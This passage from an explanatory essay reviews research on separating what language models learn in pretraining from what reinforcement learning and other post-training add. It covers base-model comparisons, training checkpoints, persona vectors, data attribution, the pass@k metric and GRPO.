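The mathematics of the training loss supports part of that worry. If a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own text, its probabilities already match the source, so on average it learns nothing. If it always favours its most likely words when writing that text, training makes it more certain of them whether or not they are right. The new text therefore has to add information that the model's probabilities lacked, such as the result of an experiment, a checked proof or a selection of the best attempts. The plan could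 work with such checks, but the learning would then come from the whole cycle of trying, checking and retraining. The plan's success therefore wouldn't refute the narrower claim about an imitator that is no longer being trained.

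## How to separate what pretraining taught from what later training added

An assistant's answers reflect every stage of its training, so on their own they can't show what it learned from next-token prediction. An assistant that solves an equation may have learned how from human text, from example answers in post-training, or from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts. Post-training can also hide what pretraining taught, for example by worsening calibration. It may also be why ChatGPT's next-word guesses were so far from people's. Researchers therefore need comparisons that leave out the later stages.

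### Testing the base model of the same family

The simplest method is to compare an assistant with the base model it came from. If the base model can already do a task, the assistant didn't need post-training to learn it. A base model's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may continue the question instead of answering it, or give the right answer in a form that the grading program rejects.

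Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models the same instructions as their post-trained versions, with no worked examples. The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough attempts they also produced correct ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short reinforcement learning mostly improved formatting, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning. A low score for a base model can therefore make post-training look more important than it is.

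The label "base model" can mislead too, because a published base model may already have been trained to answer questions. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), this stage typically uses higher-quality text or text in the form of instructions, often still with next-token prediction. Outsiders usually can't compare the base and final versions of the leading commercial models, because the companies seldom release the base versions.

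### Following a model through pretraining

Some model releases, such as Pythia and OLMo, include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. An ability that appears in a pretraining checkpoint can't have come from post-training, and the order in which abilities appear gives clues to how the model acquires them.

Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that compared small models' predictions with counts of word sequences. Early in training, the predictions most resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Trott and a colleague found that models began to distinguish the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb" after about two billion tokens of training. Around the same time, some of the models' attention heads, the components that pick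 out relevant earlier words, started to focus on the word that settles the meaning. Switching those heads off weakened the ability without removing it, so they seem to be part of the mechanism.

The same method can show when a model learns to represent a character. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint continue a story about what a character called Alex would do in some situation, after describing Alex either as intending harm or as harmless. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for "evil". Adding this direction to the activations made the model's later answers more malicious. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

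Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, although the earliest ones only roughly matched those from the end of pretraining. The traits developed at different speeds. The effect for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Preference training later weakened the effects for evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in another open model, Apertus.

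These results support the idea that post-training selects and adjusts characters that a model learned from text. But the experiment covered only four traits, three of them undesirable in an assistant, and did not test whether the helpful assistant character as a whole exists after pretraining. Also, a model that researchers can push towards a trait would not necessarily display it unprompted.

### Tracing answers to training documents

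Researchers who have the training text can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have copied the passage, but not that the passage caused the output, and the tool misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on programs with renamed variables. Every new name broke up the match, and on extracts longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method did.

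Another approach is to estimate a document's influence, meaning how much the log probability of an answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates the influence of 5 million documents on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

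If a model retrieves stored answers, the documents that influence it most should contain those answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among them, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of the most influential documents used formulas or code to explain how to calculate a slope. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and then applied it to new numbers.

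This evidence is limited because Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text and tested only problems that the models could already solve reliably. They also took the answers from instruction-tuned versions of the models but calculated the documents' effects with the base models. The influence scores are approximations, although in a separate test, removing high-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends this kind of check by changing training data to see how particular examples affect the formation of internal circuits.

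### One attempt or many

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers compare how often a model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many. They call the second figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

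| Average over both problems | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 42% | 86% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a correct one:

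1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 in the simpler formula would give 0.49, and on average that method gives too low a result.

### A reward for a whole attempt

Pretraining gives a model much more feedback per token than reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check. A 1,000-token solution gives the model 1,000 separate losses in pretraining, while an attempt of the same length gives it at most one bit of information in this kind of reinforcement learning.

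Most experiments in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training program calculates a weight for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, including any mistakes in a successful solution. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 85% of groups for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, and in 99.9% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

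Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining for the model to succeed often enough to be rewarded, but its contribution can still be large. The reward measures whether the answer is right, which the pretraining loss measures only indirectly, and the model learns from its own attempts instead of other people's text.

### The dispute of 2025

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others.

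| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve competition problems in a single attempt, but reduced the number they could solve over many attempts. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 after reinforcement learning, all among the 23 its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. By contrast, training a similar model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate however many attempts it was allowed.

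A lucky guess counts as a success in this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, 20% of attempts reason correctly, and 90%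 of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the others. The average reward is 0.26, so attempts with correct reasoning usually score above average and become more likely. Their check covers far more solutions than Yue and colleagues could read, but it relies on another language model to judge them.

Other experiments used artificial tasks to control what the model already knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model to apply individual operations to strings of characters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, and the skill carried over to longer combinations. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. *OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in mathematics. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and their accuracy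 remained near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer a way to reconcile these findings. They pretrained small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never raised the chance of solving a problem of that length within 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did raise it for longer problems. The skill also transferred to a particular kind of story if 1% of the pretraining text used that kind, but not if only 0.1% or none did.

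### The evidence from 2026

Work on existing models has mostly supported Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems for which a small Qwen model's most likely answer was correct only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossing of the curves in a 14-billion-parameter model, but tested only 30 problems.

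Some of the gain doesn't require further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes Karan and Du's method, which raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power and samples answers in proportion to the result. With a power of 4, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. On MATH500, the method came close to GRPO's results.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from, using problems in physics and mathematics. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. With enough room, the trained models were right more often on problems that both could finish. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang examined 144 cases in which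 only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. However, the starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from stronger models' solutions, so the results show that the last stage added little but not that the rest came from pretraining.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or with a random mixture of the two. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the models taught one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. The model taught both learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%, but no new strategy appeared.

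Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did observe new procedures emerging during reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. Fine-tuning the base model on its own successful attempts improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but progress soon levelled off because the model also learned the invalid steps in those attempts.

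Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, and the trained model again found valid shortcuts. In seven of nine cases, it even applied one that training had never required. But the hard problems were difficult because their step-by-step solutions exceeded the permitted length. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of them step by step. The shortcuts were new procedures, but the experiments don't show that the starting model was incapable of solving the problems.

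The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never uses, but it builds them from steps learned in earlier training. In the string experiment, this worked only when the pretraining text included those steps in sequence, not just in isolation. In published comparisons on familiar mathematics and programming problems, reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable.

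These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to leading systems trained with much more reinforcement learning. AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics in 2026, but the proofs don't show what pretraining alone can achieve, because those systems had been through extensive post-training. Testing whether a base model could find such a proof given many attempts would help little, since a model that needed a trillion attempts would not have the ability in any useful sense.

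### Base models that learn from other models' text

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it isolates what pretraining taught, but newer base models may have learned some of that from text written by language models. Recent web pages contain such text, and some developers deliberately add model-written exercises and explanations to the pretraining data.

Pretraining on text written by another model can pass on the effects of that model's post-training. Suppose an assistant learns through reinforcement learning to check its calculations, and people publish thousands of its solutions. A new base model that learns to predict those solutions may also learn to check calculations, much as a student model does in distillation. Someone testing the base model would attribute the habit to next-token prediction, which is the correct training method, but could miss that the habit originated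 in the assistant's reinforcement learning. Assistant-like characters in recent base models may also come from earlier models' post-training.

The training text for older models such as GPT-2 predates widespread chatbots, so these models avoid most of this problem, but they are far weaker than current ones. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text collected before chatbots became common and the other on a mixture that includes chatbot writing.
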